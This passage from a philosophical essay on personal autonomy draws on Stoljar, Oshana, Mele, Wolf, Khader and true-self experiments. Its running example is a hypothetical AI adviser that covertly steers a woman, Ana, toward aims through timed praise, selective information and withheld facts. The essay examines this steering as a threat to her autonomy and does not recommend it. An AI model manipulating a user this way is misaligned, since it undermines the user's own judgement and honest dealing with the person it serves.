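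In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stoljar describes strong substantive theories differently. On these theories, she writes, preferences are autonomous "if and only if" their contents correspond to what is morally permissible or correct. Such content is therefore sufficient for autonomy as well as necessary. Chess is morally permissible, so Ana's passion for it would be autonomous however she acquired it.

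The two descriptions agree about the household but not about several of the other cases.

| Ana's aim | Acceptable content is necessary, along with the procedural conditions | Acceptable content is sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Wetland, openly proposed for true reasons | Her own, because she also meets the procedural conditions | Her own |
| Wetland, proposed with a lie about floods | Not her own, if the procedural conditions exclude deception | Her own |
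| Chess, openly proposed | Her own, because she also meets the procedural conditions | Her own |
| Chess, implanted by a hypnotist | Not her own | Her own |
| Household, openly proposed because of a woman's place | Not her own | Not her own |

The last column is hard to accept. It implies that anyone with a permissible aim is autonomous, even someone whose aim was implanted by a hypnotist. This is probably not the intended meaning of the encyclopedia entry, which elsewhere treats constraints on content as necessary conditions and reports the objection that these theories make people autonomous *only if* they choose correctly. "If and only if" seems to be a loose summary of a theory that makes correct content one requirement among others.

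A defender of the adviser might argue that it left Ana's autonomy intact by giving her something good to want. That argument requires acceptable content to be sufficient for autonomy, whereas the claim that the household aim is not her own requires it only to be necessary. Under a strong substantive theory that supplements a procedural one, an aim can therefore fail because of its content, but the wetland aim can't pass until we know how Ana came to want it. In the version with an open proposal and true reasons, the verdict depends mostly on the procedural conditions, and a theorist unaware of the feminist intuition would reach the same one.

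Charles, however, says that strong substantive theorists turn from the procedure to the person's understanding of herself and her situation, instead of adding to the procedure. A theorist who drops the procedure altogether can't appeal to it in the case of the hypnotist. But it wouldn't follow that good content is enough. Benson, for example, requires a person to understand the norms that others will apply to her conduct, and having a permissible hobby is no evidence that she does.

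Babbitt gives the best reason to think that content might sometimes make up for a lack of reflection. If perfect reasoning would leave the Deferential Wife deferential, then reasoning can't free her. Something else has to, perhaps a friendship or a political movement, and she may not have chosen the change. Charles quotes Babbitt's warning that if we take individuality to mean living one's life "from the inside", any attempt to change people's norms already looks like a threat to autonomy. An AI adviser might bring about such a change, and it would be strange to insist that the wife was more autonomous before it.

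Even so, Babbitt's argument doesn't show that acquiring a worthwhile aim is enough for autonomy. The wife becomes more autonomous because she comes to see herself as someone whose interests count, and she can then use that understanding to judge other aims, including those her adviser recommends. Ana gains nothing comparable merely by coming to want a wetland. A woman could also stop deferring to her husband and defer just as unthinkingly to an adviser who recommends better aims.

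### Power over one's life

Marina Oshana would judge Ana's circumstances rather than her aims. As quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she *is* subservient". Rubel and colleagues describe Oshana's contrasting case of a successful professional woman who has money and education but longs to defer to a controlling partner. Oshana counts her as autonomous because she still controls her life, even though she is not living as she would like. By this standard Ana is autonomous as long as she has her income and can change her mind, whichever aim she holds. She would lose her autonomy if she moved in with her brother and gave him control of her money, so that she could no longer leave. She could also lose it at the wetland if she gave the project her savings and lived on the site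 in a caravan from which the manager could evict her at will. Because Oshana's theory judges circumstances, the encyclopedia calls it content-neutral in a sense, although Martin lists it among the strong substantive theories.

Rubel and colleagues combine Oshana's approach with Christman's in a book on automated decision systems, such as those that rate teachers or assess the risk posed by criminal defendants. They want an "ecumenical" account of autonomy that philosophers on both sides can use, and their account requires both procedural and substantive independence. Procedural independence includes the ability to reflect, minimal rationality and some degree of authenticity. *Substantive independence* here means Oshana's social conditions, such as reasonable security, enough money not to be under someone else's control, and freedom to hold unpopular values without reprisal. It does not mean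 the self-reliance that feminist critics of autonomy had in mind.

The openly proposed wetland meets both requirements, since Ana has reflected, she has an income and nobody will punish her if she refuses. The case involving the lie about floods does not meet both. Rubel and colleagues hold that deceit undermines autonomy, and they count freedom from seriously limiting misinformation as part of substantive independence. Like the supplementing theories, their account has two parts, and satisfying one doesn't make up for failing the other.

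But neither part restricts the content of a person's aims. The household aim that the AI openly proposed therefore seems to pass too, at least until Ana acts on it and becomes dependent on her brother. Rubel and colleagues might call the claim about a woman's place misinformation, but this objection is weak when the AI has also set out the alternatives. They point out that Christman and Oshana often agree that someone has been wronged even when the two disagree about whether she is autonomous. One example is a woman who grew up in oppressive circumstances and has accepted them. That agreement depends on other people having limited the woman's life. Nobody has limited Ana's, so anyone who thinks her household aim is not her own needs a test of content or belief in addition to both kinds of independence.

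It is also somewhat unclear how much the account demands. Rubel and colleagues include authenticity in procedural independence, but they treat it as evidence of autonomy rather than as necessary or sufficient for it. If a person would feel alienated from her values on reflection, something has probably gone wrong with her circumstances. This is a sensible way to assess an institution that affects thousands of people, but it is less helpful for assessing one woman's aim.

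### The right value in a subordinating form

Tests of content also have difficulty with women who want the right thing but pursue it in a way that keeps them subordinate. Martin calls this "thwarted autonomy". One of her cases is a Duke University student who had appeared in violent, misogynistic pornography, which a classmate revealed in 2014. In the films, men degraded and abused her, but she told an interviewer that the work made her feel like a "strong, independent woman" and had given her back her agency. She said she could refuse whenever she liked.

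Her other case comes from Susan Bordo's study of anorexia. Bordo noticed that anorexic women often described the mature female body as needy and out of control, and associated freedom and self-mastery with the mind and with men. She interpreted their self-starvation partly as an unconscious protest against the place their culture gave them. The protest left them physically frail, took up much of their time and energy, and made them conform to the old ideal of a woman who denies her own desires.

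Martin argues that a substantivist can explain what goes wrong in these cases but not what goes right. The women pass if we judge them by the value they pursue, since they want independence and control over their lives, but they fail if we judge them by what they do to get it. They also haven't simply accepted oppressive norms, since they are partly rebelling against them. On Martin's own *expressivist* view, which draws on Hegel, people begin with only a vague sense of what they value and learn more by acting on it in the ways their society offers. Someone who cares about justice might start by posting about it online, find this shallow and join a local group instead. In a sexist society, many of the ways a woman can express a wish for independence are themselves demeaning.

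Bordo's interpretation is hard to test because the protest is supposed to be unconscious, and a procedural theorist could reply that a dangerous illness has impaired the women's competence. The student is a stronger case, since she could explain her reasons and nothing suggests that she reasoned badly. But the evidence about her consists of press interviews, and someone under public attack has good reason to say that she is in control.

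The problem can arise for Ana without any false belief about women. Suppose she tells the AI adviser that what she misses most about her job is being in charge of something. The adviser openly suggests that she run her brother's household, where everyone would depend on her and nobody would question her decisions about meals or laundry. She agrees, and over the next few years she gives up her other plans and arranges her days around his. Neither she nor the AI mentions a woman's place. Her aim will pass a test of the value she is pursuing but may fail a test of the life she has taken on, and strong substantive theorists have not said which description of her aim they mean to judge.

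## Is a worthwhile aim still one's own if it was instilled covertly?

Restoring a wetland is a worthwhile aim, so if it is not Ana's own in the covert version of her case, the reason must be something the adviser did. A similar case in Alfred Mele's 1995 book *Autonomous Agents* suggests that a person's values can be good, and have her full approval, without being hers. Susan Wolf's work on freedom suggests that how someone came to have a good aim matters less than whether she can see what is good about it.

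### Ann and Beth

In *The Threat from Manipulation Arguments*, Matheson (2018) quotes a short version of Mele's case. Ann is a philosopher who works tirelessly at teaching, research and her duties to colleagues. Beth is just as talented but enjoys other things more, and does only as much academic work as she must. Their dean wants more work from Beth. On the dean's orders, psychologists trace Ann's industry to her hierarchy of values, and neuroscientists implant the same hierarchy in Beth and erase all her competing values. Beth is now as devoted to her job as Ann is, and she approves of her new life when she reflects on it.

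Beth, like the brainwashed twin in the hypnotist objection, satisfies Harry Frankfurt's test of endorsement. Matheson adds that she could also meet other tests of her present mind, since we can stipulate that she responds to reasons, including moral ones, that her reasoning fits her new character, and that her desire to work is not irresistible. Her new values are not oppressive, because diligence is not servile and no norm of femininity motivates her. Yet the natural judgement is that Ann's devotion is her own and Beth's is not, at least at first. If that is right, an aim can have good content and its holder's sincere approval and still not be her own.

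Beth's situation differs from Ana's in ways that could explain the judgement. The neuroscientists took away things Beth cared about, whereas the adviser added an aim to a life that had just lost its main occupation. The dean also wanted Beth's output, not her happiness. The neuroscientists changed Beth without involving her at all, while Ana read what the AI chose for her, liked it and enjoyed the praise.

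Interference with the brain doesn't seem to be the problem in itself. Matheson imagines that the neuroscientists remove only a few of Beth's childhood memories, after which she sends someone a rude email. It isn't clear why this should excuse the email. William Lycan, whom Matheson quotes, thinks we object because the victim is "the puppet of another person". But Matheson believes that people can seem no more responsible when a force without intentions has changed them. If a fever had wiped out Beth's old values and left her with Ann's, nobody would be controlling her, but her sudden love of committee work would still seem to have little to do with her.

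The fever suggests that the dean's control matters less than the fact that Beth's own judgement played no part in the change. Some philosophers say the manipulation *bypassed* her. Experiments on ordinary judgements also suggest this matters, since people hold a manipulated person least responsible when the manipulator bypasses her own thinking.

Ana's adviser bypassed much less, because it could influence her only through what she noticed and enjoyed. Whether this difference matters depends on what a theory requires of a person's history. Some theories require that she contributed to her own development, which Ana did and Beth did not. Others require only that certain influences be absent, and if covert steering is one of them, neither Ana nor Beth meets the requirement.

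Frankfurt would treat Beth like the brainwashed twin and deny that her history matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this is "to bite a fairly large bullet". Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, agrees with Frankfurt and defends the conclusion using a nastier case from Mele, in which manipulators turn a woman, also named Beth, into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert argues that if she injures someone out of malice, it is reasonable to blame her, because blame is a response to the ill will people show in their actions, and her ill will is real.

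That seems right about blame, but it leaves open whose values they are. A student might be grateful to the industrious Beth for two pages of comments on his essay and still think the dean had done something terrible to her. A person can also be autonomous without being responsible, as Paul Benson recognised when he revised his theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on personal autonomy likewise allows that an autonomous person might do wrong without being to blame. Much of the literature on manipulation is about responsibility, so its conclusions are only indirect evidence about autonomy.

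### What Wolf would need to know about Ana

In *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, Wolf (1987) introduced JoJo, the son of a vicious dictator. JoJo grows up admiring his father, comes to share his values and, as an adult, has people imprisoned or tortured on a whim. He is glad to be this sort of man, so his actions express his deepest self. Wolf argues that he is still not responsible for them, because his upbringing has left him unable to see that they are wrong. She calls the ability he lacks *sanity*. She makes it a condition of responsibility because the obvious alternative, requiring people to have created themselves, is impossible to meet.

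As Talbert points out, JoJo's past matters to Wolf only because it explains the incapacity that excuses him. If a head injury had left him equally unable to recognise cruelty as wrong, she would still excuse him.

Wolf (1980), in *Asymmetrical freedom*, argues that someone who does wrong is responsible only if she could have done otherwise, whereas someone who does the right thing for the right reasons is free and responsible even if she could not have. For example, a woman who finds a wallet containing somebody's rent money might be unable to keep it because she sees what the loss would mean to the owner. It would be odd to say that she would be freer if she could ignore this.

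According to a review of Wolf's later book, *Freedom Within Reason*, she claims that no responsible agent would want the ability to act contrary to reason, and that responsibility instead requires the ability to act in accordance with the true and the good. *Freedom and Reason*, an essay on Wolf, adds that in her view a person can be free without being the ultimate source of their own activities.

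Wolf would therefore not object that someone else started Ana on the wetland. She would ask whether Ana can *now* recognise the reasons that make the restoration worthwhile and act on them. Suppose a survey finds that the digging would release old industrial waste into the river. If Ana would change her plans in response, but would carry on restoring the site if the adviser stopped praising her, she is acting for the good the restoration can do, whatever attracted her at first. If she would dig regardless of the waste, or lose interest within a week of the last compliment, she may be doing a good thing, but not for the reasons that make it good, and the 1980 argument would not apply to her.

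The adviser's method still matters on this view, as JoJo's childhood does. Good timing and accurate praise may leave Ana's judgement of the wetland as sound as it was. Selecting what she hears is more dangerous, because she can't respond to a reason she has never come across. If the AI hid from her that the council had planned to build cheap housing on the site, she might know a great deal about its herons and still not realise that her decision also affected housing.

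Wolf's *Freedom Within Reason* counts some forces beyond our control as "friends to freedom" because they give us our powers of reason. An adviser that taught Ana to tell a snipe from a sandpiper would be such a friend, even if it never mentioned that it aimed to interest her in marshes. It would be less of a friend if it limited what she could find out.

In the covert household, Ana acts on a bad reason, so on Wolf's view she is responsible only if she could have seen that it was bad. Unlike JoJo, she presumably could still come to see that the norm about a woman's place is false, since nothing in the constructed case rules this out.

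If Beth now sees why students deserve careful teaching, and teaches carefully for that reason, she seems to meet Wolf's condition as fully as Ann does. Mele's readers may find this hard to accept. It is easier to believe if the condition concerns who deserves credit for good teaching than if it concerns whether Beth is leading her own life.

But good reasons usually support many different lives. Beth's old pursuits may have been worthwhile, and Ana could have taught adults to read instead of restoring a wetland. The reasons for restoring the wetland explain why it is worth doing, but not why Ana is doing it rather than teaching. In the covert version, she is doing it largely because the adviser picked it. Wolf's asymmetry is between acting rightly and acting wrongly, so it helps little when all the options are good. If Ana can see and respond to the reasons for her aim, she is not in JoJo's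 position, but she could also have responded to the reasons for many other aims that the adviser might have given her.

### The comparison with bringing up children

Children get most of their first values from adults who never asked their permission. A father who wants his daughter to be generous waits until she has plenty of sweets before suggesting that she share them. He reads her stories in which greedy animals come to a bad end, and he praises her when she gives something away. He doesn't tell her what he is trying to do. He uses the same methods of timing, selection and praise as the adviser, yet if the daughter is generous at 45, hardly anyone would doubt that her generosity is her own.

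Undisclosed influence does not always make a value alien to the person who holds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes *basic* autonomy, the minimum of being responsible and independent enough to speak for oneself, from *ideal* autonomy, which means being as authentic and free of manipulation as possible. Few people, if any, may reach the ideal, but a plausible account of basic autonomy has to include most adults. It could not do so if a covertly encouraged value were never a person's own.

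The comparison also works fairly well when an adult is new to a subject. Someone who has never looked closely at a marsh has no opinion of marshes to override, and can't tell in advance whether she would like to know more. A friend who suspects that Ana would love birds might take her for a walk at dawn in April without saying why. If Ana comes home wanting binoculars, the friend has given her a chance to discover an interest.

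Ana differs from the child in other respects. A small child has no settled outlook for her parents to consult, and they can't avoid shaping her, since neglecting her would shape her too. Ana had an outlook of her own, and the adviser could have asked her about it. It could also have told her what it was doing, as an adviser with the same aim for her does in the open version of the case.

Parents' influence also tends to meet opposition, and children tend to discover it eventually. The daughter visits other families, quarrels with her father at fifteen and recognises the trick with the sweets when she has children herself. Her generosity has survived these challenges by the time anyone calls it her own. Ana's aim is at most a year old, and the adviser that produced it may still be choosing what she hears about it.

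To see how much depends on age, we can keep the parent but make the child an adult. Suppose Ana's mother had steered her towards restoring the wetland by ringing whenever she sounded low, passing on only the encouraging news and admiring every step she took. Many people would call this meddling, even if they thought the restoration was a good idea, but they would mostly be objecting to how her mother had treated her. Ana could find out, be cross for a month and carry on with the restoration as keenly as before.

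How an aim was instilled matters as well as the person's age, because parents can indoctrinate children as well as educate them. The daughter whose father encouraged her to share would be a different case if he had punished her whenever she asked why she should. Garnett (2015), in *Freedom and Indoctrination*, argues that ordinary indoctrination damages a kind of freedom he calls *social autonomy*, and that this also explains what is wrong with more fanciful cases of manipulation. If so, an adviser can't defend itself by saying that it did no more than some parents do.

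Mele's theory can account for both the damage to Ana's autonomy and her chance of recovering it because, as his example of Alice's heroin addiction showed, he separates developing a desire autonomously from continuing to hold it autonomously. Weimer explains that Mele also considers whether a person is autonomous in how the desire influences her actions. In the covert version, Ana was not fully autonomous in developing her wish to restore the wetland. She may come to hold it autonomously if she learns what the adviser left out and keeps the aim when she could have dropped it. The wish may also move her to act without compelling her.

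Even Beth's devotion might become her own in time, though this would be harder for her than for Ana because the neuroscientists erased the values she would have used to object to it. Matheson, too, is most confident in the judgement against Beth when it concerns her first actions after the brainwashing. This gradual view fits the facts about upbringing better than a rule that a value's first cause determines whose it is. A grown woman's generosity is hers largely because of what she has done with it since her father taught it to her, not because he taught it openly.

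### Do good changes look more authentic than bad ones?

The verdicts on Beth, JoJo and Ana rest largely on intuition. Psychologists have found that people's intuitions about what is truly a person's own depend partly on whether they approve of it. This is a reason to be especially careful with the wetland case, where the aim is worthwhile but was instilled covertly.

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) studied beliefs about the *true self*, meaning the deepest and most essential part of a person. In the first study, 130 participants read about people whose behaviour had changed. They said whether each change came from the person's true self, from a "surface self" made up of what the person had learned from society or others, or from neither. They chose the true self more often for morally good changes than for morally bad ones. In the second study, 201 participants judged changes on which liberals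 and conservatives disagree, and each group tended to attribute the changes that fitted its own values to the true self.

In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, the psychologists Lee and Feldman repeated both studies with 803 Americans recruited online, having registered their design beforehand. Each participant in the first study judged four good changes, four bad ones and four neutral ones. On average, participants attributed 2.72 of the good changes to the true self, compared with 2.14 of the bad ones and 1.46 of the neutral ones. About 65% attributed a good change involving alcoholism to the true self, and about 35% did so for the bad version. The effect was roughly half as large as in the original study. Partial eta squared, which measures how much of the variation a factor explains, was .20 compared with .39.

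The pattern did not appear in every story. There was no clear difference for a change in a romantic partner, and for a change in a boss, more people traced the bad change than the good one to the true self. But when participants instead rated each change on a nine-point scale, the good version scored higher in all eight moral stories.

The effect was much larger in the second study than in the original, with a partial eta squared of .35 compared with .04. The table gives Lee and Feldman's average ratings, on a nine-point scale, of how far a change showed the person's true self emerging.

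| Direction of the change | Liberal participants (414) | Conservative participants (218) |
|---|---|---|
| Towards liberal values | 6.11 | 5.57 |
| Towards conservative values | 4.89 | 6.63 |

Other research suggests that the tendency extends beyond beliefs about the true self. People's approval of someone's behaviour can also affect whether they say that the person values something, is happy, is weak-willed or deserves praise. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) ran five experiments using materials from earlier studies of these judgements to test whether beliefs about a good true self explained the pattern. Lee and Feldman also cite a 2017 review by Nina Strohminger, Joshua Knobe and George Newman on how moral judgement influences the true self. They suggest that the tendency may come from *psychological essentialism*, the habit of thinking that things have a hidden inner nature.

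Two of the changes in the second study are close to Ana's aims. In one story a person who denied global warming comes to support the environment, and in another a sexist person comes to favour equality. None of the stories Lee and Feldman describe involves an adviser who secretly causes the change, so applying the results to Ana is an extrapolation. Still, the same tendency might affect how a reader judges her. A reader who approves of wetlands may think that Ana's love of nature was in her all along and that the year only uncovered it. The same reader may think that the AI put the household aim into her, although it used the same timing, selection and praise. He would conclude that covert means do less damage when the aim is good, but that conclusion might only reflect his approval of the aim.

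Knowing about the adviser's influence might not correct this. The original question made participants choose between the true self and the surface self, meaning what a person has learned from others, and relational theorists deny that people have to choose. Lee and Feldman also let participants rate the two separately from 0 to 100. Good changes got higher ratings than bad ones for the true self (about 68 compared with 55), but almost the same ratings for the surface self (47 and 48). So participants did not seem to think that society had contributed less to the good changes. They could presumably know everything about Ana's adviser and still see the wetland as more truly hers than the household.

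Procedural theorists can't assume that their verdicts escape this tendency. Although John Christman's tests are neutral about content, anyone applying them to the covert versions has to guess how Ana would react on learning what the AI had done, and their own values may influence the guess. A reader who loves wetlands will easily imagine her forgiving it, while a reader who hates the idea of a woman's place will picture her walking out of her brother's kitchen.

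The experiments don't refute substantive theories. They show that approval affects judgements of authenticity, but not whether it distorts them. If an aim's content does bear on whether it is a person's own, people who judge well should be sensitive to that content. Similarly, we are readier to say that someone knows a thing if we think it is true, and rightly, because nobody can know what is false. The experiments also concern the true self, which is not the same as autonomy. A man might believe that he is cruel at heart and still govern himself well by never acting cruelly.

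But the second study does weaken arguments for substantive theories that appeal to intuition. Liberals and conservatives disagree about which changes reveal a person's true self, and they can't both be right. A substantive theorist can say that one side has the wrong values, but she can't offer her intuition as evidence to someone on that side whose opposing intuition is just as firm.

The feminist intuition may partly come from the same tendency to see less of the true self in changes one thinks are bad. But the tendency is probably too weak to fully explain the intuition, which has no exceptions. Lee and Feldman's participants still attributed slightly more than half of the bad changes to the true self.

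Wolf's use of JoJo faces a more direct challenge, because she relied on what she took to be most people's untutored reaction to him. *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* (2010) reports that experimental data on those reactions do not seem to support her. This result weakens her example more than her argument that nobody needs the ability to act against good reasons, since that argument does not depend on JoJo.

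Critics also object that Mele's thought experiments rely on intuition. *On Manipulated Agents and History-Sensitive Compatibilism* (2021) suggests that people who don't share his reactions may have a different idea of what moral responsibility is. Among people who do share them, a belief that the true self is good does not easily explain the judgement about Beth. If they admire devoted teachers, that belief should incline them to say that the dean brought out the real Beth, but they say the opposite. Because their judgement goes against their approval of her devotion, it is better evidence than a judgement that matched it, unless they privately preferred Beth as she was before, when she went home at five.

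## Is the trouble with oppressive aims a loss of autonomy, or a loss of well-being and equality?

Suppose an AI openly persuades Ana to restore a wetland. Her friend will probably be pleased for her. If the AI instead openly persuades her to serve her brother's household because that is a woman's place, the friend will probably worry. Strong substantive theorists take this worry as a sign that the household aim is not Ana's own. But the friend might think that the aim is entirely Ana's and that it is bad for her, or that it makes her less than her brother's equal. If this explanation is right, the two aims differ in well-being and justice, and that difference is not evidence about autonomy.

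### Self-rule and right rule

The rival explanation relies on Paul Benson's distinction between *self-rule* and *right rule*, which means living as one ought to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics say that strong substantive theorists conflate the two. The summary of *Feminist Intuitions and the Normative Substance of Autonomy* attributes this complaint to the conviction that people who rule themselves must be free to adopt values other than those a substantive theorist prescribes.

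A man who spends his inheritance on a hopeless restaurant has self-rule without right rule, because the choice is his own but a bad one. A miser whom a hypnotist has made generous has right rule without self-rule. If oppressive aims reduce well-being and equality rather than autonomy, as the rival explanation holds, then Ana is like the restaurant owner when the AI openly persuades her to serve her brother. She still has self-rule but lacks right rule.

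A substantive theorist who excludes servile aims but not foolish ones has to explain how Ana's aim differs from the restaurant owner's. The best answer is probably that a woman who treats her brother's wishes as orders is mistaken about who should govern her, while the restaurant owner is mistaken only about money. But people can decide for themselves to take orders, as Garnett's volunteer soldier does. The theorist still has to explain why such a decision would not be self-rule if it rested on a false belief about women.

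### Aims that are bad for the person who has them

Serene Khader developed the well-being part of the rival explanation. Her 2011 book on adaptive preferences discusses women who malnourish themselves so that their male relatives can eat, and women who endorse genital cutting. Stoljar reports in Veltman and Piper's collection that Khader thinks the main problem with such preferences is that they are inconsistent with the women's flourishing. Khader argued that neither procedural nor substantive tests show that the women lack autonomy. In 2012 she allowed that adaptive preferences sometimes reveal compromised autonomy, though they need not.

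On this account, an aid worker who meets a woman eating too little has good reason to help her get more food, and doesn't first have to decide whether her preference for eating so little is really her own. The aid worker should still ask her about it. Khader thinks that people in bad circumstances often know better than outsiders what they would lose if things changed.

Clare Chambers also considers equality. She holds that a choice calls for concern when society encourages people to choose something that leaves them worse off than others. A choice can fit this description however carefully the person reflected on it. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, notes that Chambers supports a ban on breast implants. A woman who refuses implants on her own does little to change what people expect of women's bodies, and a ban might be the best way to give everyone the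 chance to live without that expectation.

Chambers's two conditions distinguish between Ana's aims without requiring a claim about whether they are her own. The adviser influenced her towards both, but only the household aim leaves her worse off than the brother she serves. Society also presses the norm behind that aim on women generally, so the adviser isn't the only influence.

The rival explanation also has to account for why anyone would mistake a harmful or unjust aim for one that isn't the person's own. Harm alone can't be the reason, because few people would doubt that restoring the wetland was Ana's own aim even if it ruined her health. Injustice alone doesn't seem to be the reason either, because Meyers's macho man has unjust aims and many people would say they are his. Chambers's combination of social influence and disadvantage fits better. When the person society has influenced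 is also the one who loses by it, people naturally say that society has done something to her, and can then easily add that the aim isn't hers.

That is a conjecture about the intuition, and a substantive theorist could reply that the last step is correct, because society gave the woman this aim for other people's benefit and so it belongs to them and not to her. But that reply depends on where the aim came from, so it fits a woman raised to serve better than it fits Ana, who came to the aim at 45 after hearing the reasons and the alternatives.

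### The fox and the runner

A loss of well-being or equality doesn't explain what is troubling about every adaptive preference. Nobody has wronged Jon Elster's fox, who stops wanting the grapes he can't reach, and he is probably happier for it. Elster is concerned with how the fox's desire changes, because it happens without the fox noticing and serves to relieve the discomfort of wanting something he can't have.

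*Character planning* can also produce the same preference. A fox who planned his character would admit that the grapes were out of reach, see no point in longing for them and train himself to like blackberries. Elster also distinguishes learning from adaptation. In his example, a farm labourer resists moving to the city for factory work but comes to prefer city life after trying it. His new preference is stable because it is based on experience, whereas a preference based on resignation is likely to reverse when the old options return.

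Ana lost her job before the adviser gave her either aim, so she could resemble the fox. Suppose she now says that she never cared for her old work. If she would go back as soon as her employer offered her the job again, she was probably consoling herself. If she has found, after a year among the herons, that she likes this life better, she has learned something, as the labourer did. If she had asked the AI to help her care about something new, she would have been planning her own character. In the covert versions, the adviser plans it instead.

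Christman's chapter in Veltman and Piper's collection gives another reason to separate injustice from loss of autonomy. He compares people coping with accidents to people coping with oppression. Abby, a runner, changes what she values after an accident disables her. Bernice, after a similar accident, uses her wheelchair but bitterly refuses to adjust to her new life. Irina, whom others forced into sex work, rejects the identity of a prostitute and thinks of herself as a survivor.

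Christman thinks that Abby and Irina keep a kind of autonomy and that Bernice has lost much of hers, because she can no longer see her decisions as coming from someone she accepts being. He reaches this verdict even though Irina has suffered a terrible injustice and Bernice has suffered none, so whether a constraint came from injustice or bad luck does not settle the question for him. His verdict on Bernice is debatable, since a person can be bitter about a real loss and still run her own life. But the comparison shows that someone could condemn what happened to Irina without saying that she has stopped governing herself.

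### What Khader thinks autonomy is for

Khader's 2020 article is about how feminists should choose between theories of autonomy. Her argument has five steps:

1. Feminists have conflicting intuitions about autonomy under oppression, so intuitions can't settle which theory to adopt.
2. Autonomy is a term of art that philosophers use for particular purposes, so feminists should ask how well each theory serves those purposes in the unjust world that exists.
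3. Two purposes matter especially to feminists. Autonomy serves as an *ideal of character*, which should help people resist oppression, and as a *limit on paternalism*.
4. Theories that make good social conditions part of autonomy serve both purposes badly.
5. So feminists should not adopt those theories.

Khader illustrates the conflict in the first step with a victim of racism who joins an anti-racist movement. Some philosophers regard such a person as a model of autonomy, but Oshana thinks the case shows how oppression diminishes autonomy.

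Khader criticises theories she calls *socially constitutive*, including Oshana's, Mackenzie's, and the one Stoljar proposed in 2014. She does not criticise causal theories, and she exempts Westlund's theory because she reads it as requiring only a disposition in the person herself.

Khader tests these theories as ideals of character using the example of Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour. If Lydia straightens her hair, dresses expensively and asserts herself only indirectly, her colleagues are more likely to think her competent and she may get better cases. Conforming also helps to keep those expectations in place, but refusing would probably damage her career.

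A theorist might say that autonomy includes taking the opportunities that make for a good life in Lydia's own society. She then has to recommend the hair straightener, which is odd if the ideal of autonomy is meant to help women resist oppression. Another might say that autonomous people live as equals. She has to tell Lydia to act as if her colleagues already treated her as an equal, and Lydia will suffer for it. A third could say only that Lydia ought to have better options, but this is a judgement on her society and doesn't help Lydia decide what to do.

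Socially constitutive theories also set weak limits on paternalism. If autonomy protects people from interference, and freedom from oppression is part of autonomy, then oppressed people have less protection by definition. A theorist might even see coercion as a way to increase their autonomy, if it brought them better opportunities. Khader thinks this overlooks what Uma Narayan calls women's "real stakes" in unjust arrangements. In Narayan's example, women veil partly because they live on the income from a shrine, and the shrine's appeal depends on their visible purity. Closing the shrine to free them would take away their income.

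The second step of the argument is the most open to question, because a useful definition may still be false. Khader replies that when several reasonable conceptions compete, we have some choice about which to adopt and should consider the consequences of our choice. This reply seems fair where intuitions are divided, but it would not justify a theory on which the hypnotist's victim governs herself, however useful that theory was.

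### Does the argument reach tests of content?

Khader's main argument is against conditions on a person's society, so it does not apply to a rule against servile aims, which she classes as a condition on a person's mind. Ana also has money and alternatives, so a theorist who looked only at social conditions would have no reason to deny that she is autonomous when the AI openly proposes the household.

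Some of Khader's arguments apply to aims shaped by AI. She agrees with Christman that any theory that restricts which aims can count as autonomous invalidates the choices of people who choose the "wrong" kind of life. She also thinks that any theory on which oppressed people have less autonomy could encourage others to coerce them.

Khader, in *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, applies the criticism to tests of content, though she concedes that the connection is weaker. Oppressed people are the most likely to fail such tests because they are the most likely to absorb norms that say they count for less. She compares a girl who believes that women should not earn an income with a boy who believes he should earn one because he is a boy. Something is wrong with the girl's belief, but both children got their beliefs through socialisation, and Khader finds it strange to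 say that they differ in autonomy. A loss of well-being and equality can explain the difference, since the girl's norm would leave her dependent on someone else's money and the boy's would not.

However, unequal results alone can't refute a content test. Khader notes that oppressed people are also especially likely to fall short on Meyers's and Friedman's procedural theories, because nobody encouraged them to develop reflective skills. She finds this less troubling because it is a fact about their upbringing and not part of the theory. But defenders of content tests can say the same, because their theory implies that anyone who accepts servility lacks autonomy in that respect, but leaves open how many oppressed women accept it.

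### Does calling an aim non-autonomous invite interference?

Fear of paternalism leads several philosophers to prefer undemanding theories of autonomy. Narayan wants to limit what the state may do to adults who choose voluntarily. She also objects to portraying oppressed women as capable only of "zombielike acquiescence" to patriarchal norms. In 2004, Christman accused Oshana's theory of *perfectionism*, meaning that it builds an ideal of how to live into the definition of autonomy. Oshana's ideal is egalitarian, and Christman objected that by her standard only egalitarian political arrangements would be consistent with personal autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites both Christman and Jules Holroyd for the objection that theories like Oshana's permit paternalism or rely on perfectionism.

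Daventry replies by distinguishing political autonomy, which concerns whether a person has the authority to govern herself, from personal autonomy, which concerns whether she is in fact doing so. Having the authority plausibly requires less than actually governing herself. For example, a town council can have the authority to run a town even if a local businessman actually runs it, and this does not mean that outsiders may take over. Daventry also cites Suzy Killmister, who holds that the capacity for autonomy is enough to make someone a political equal. A theorist can therefore say that Ana is not governing herself when she serves her brother, and also that nobody may stop her.

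Daventry answers the charge of disrespect in a similar way. When Stoljar said that Luker's interviewees had not chosen autonomously, she was criticising the society that taught them false norms, and she did not imply that the women were to blame. People who fall short of full autonomy may also be very good at making the best of bad options, and a theorist can admire them for it. Daventry thinks calling them fully autonomous out of politeness would hide one of the harms oppression has done to them.

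Stoljar takes the same side. She discussed perfectionism in a 2017 article and again in a 2024 essay. The encyclopedia cites the 2024 essay, along with Daventry's article, for the view that denying someone's autonomy does not in itself imply disrespect. On interference, Khader reports two replies that Stoljar gave in 2014. The first is that autonomy requires the *freedom* to act otherwise than an oppressive norm demands, which is no reason to force anyone to do so. The second is that whether coercion is justified depends on harm, not on a lack of autonomy.

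Khader finds such replies ad hoc. She asks why the mere opportunity to live free of oppressive norms should be enough if actually living free of them is what makes a life autonomous. The usual reason for not forcing people to use their opportunities is respect for their autonomy, but on this theory oppressed people don't have enough autonomy. Khader isn't satisfied by Mackenzie's division of autonomy into dimensions either. To protect people from having opportunities imposed on them, Mackenzie would have to say that self-governance outweighs self-determination, which would make self-governance look like the true core of autonomy.

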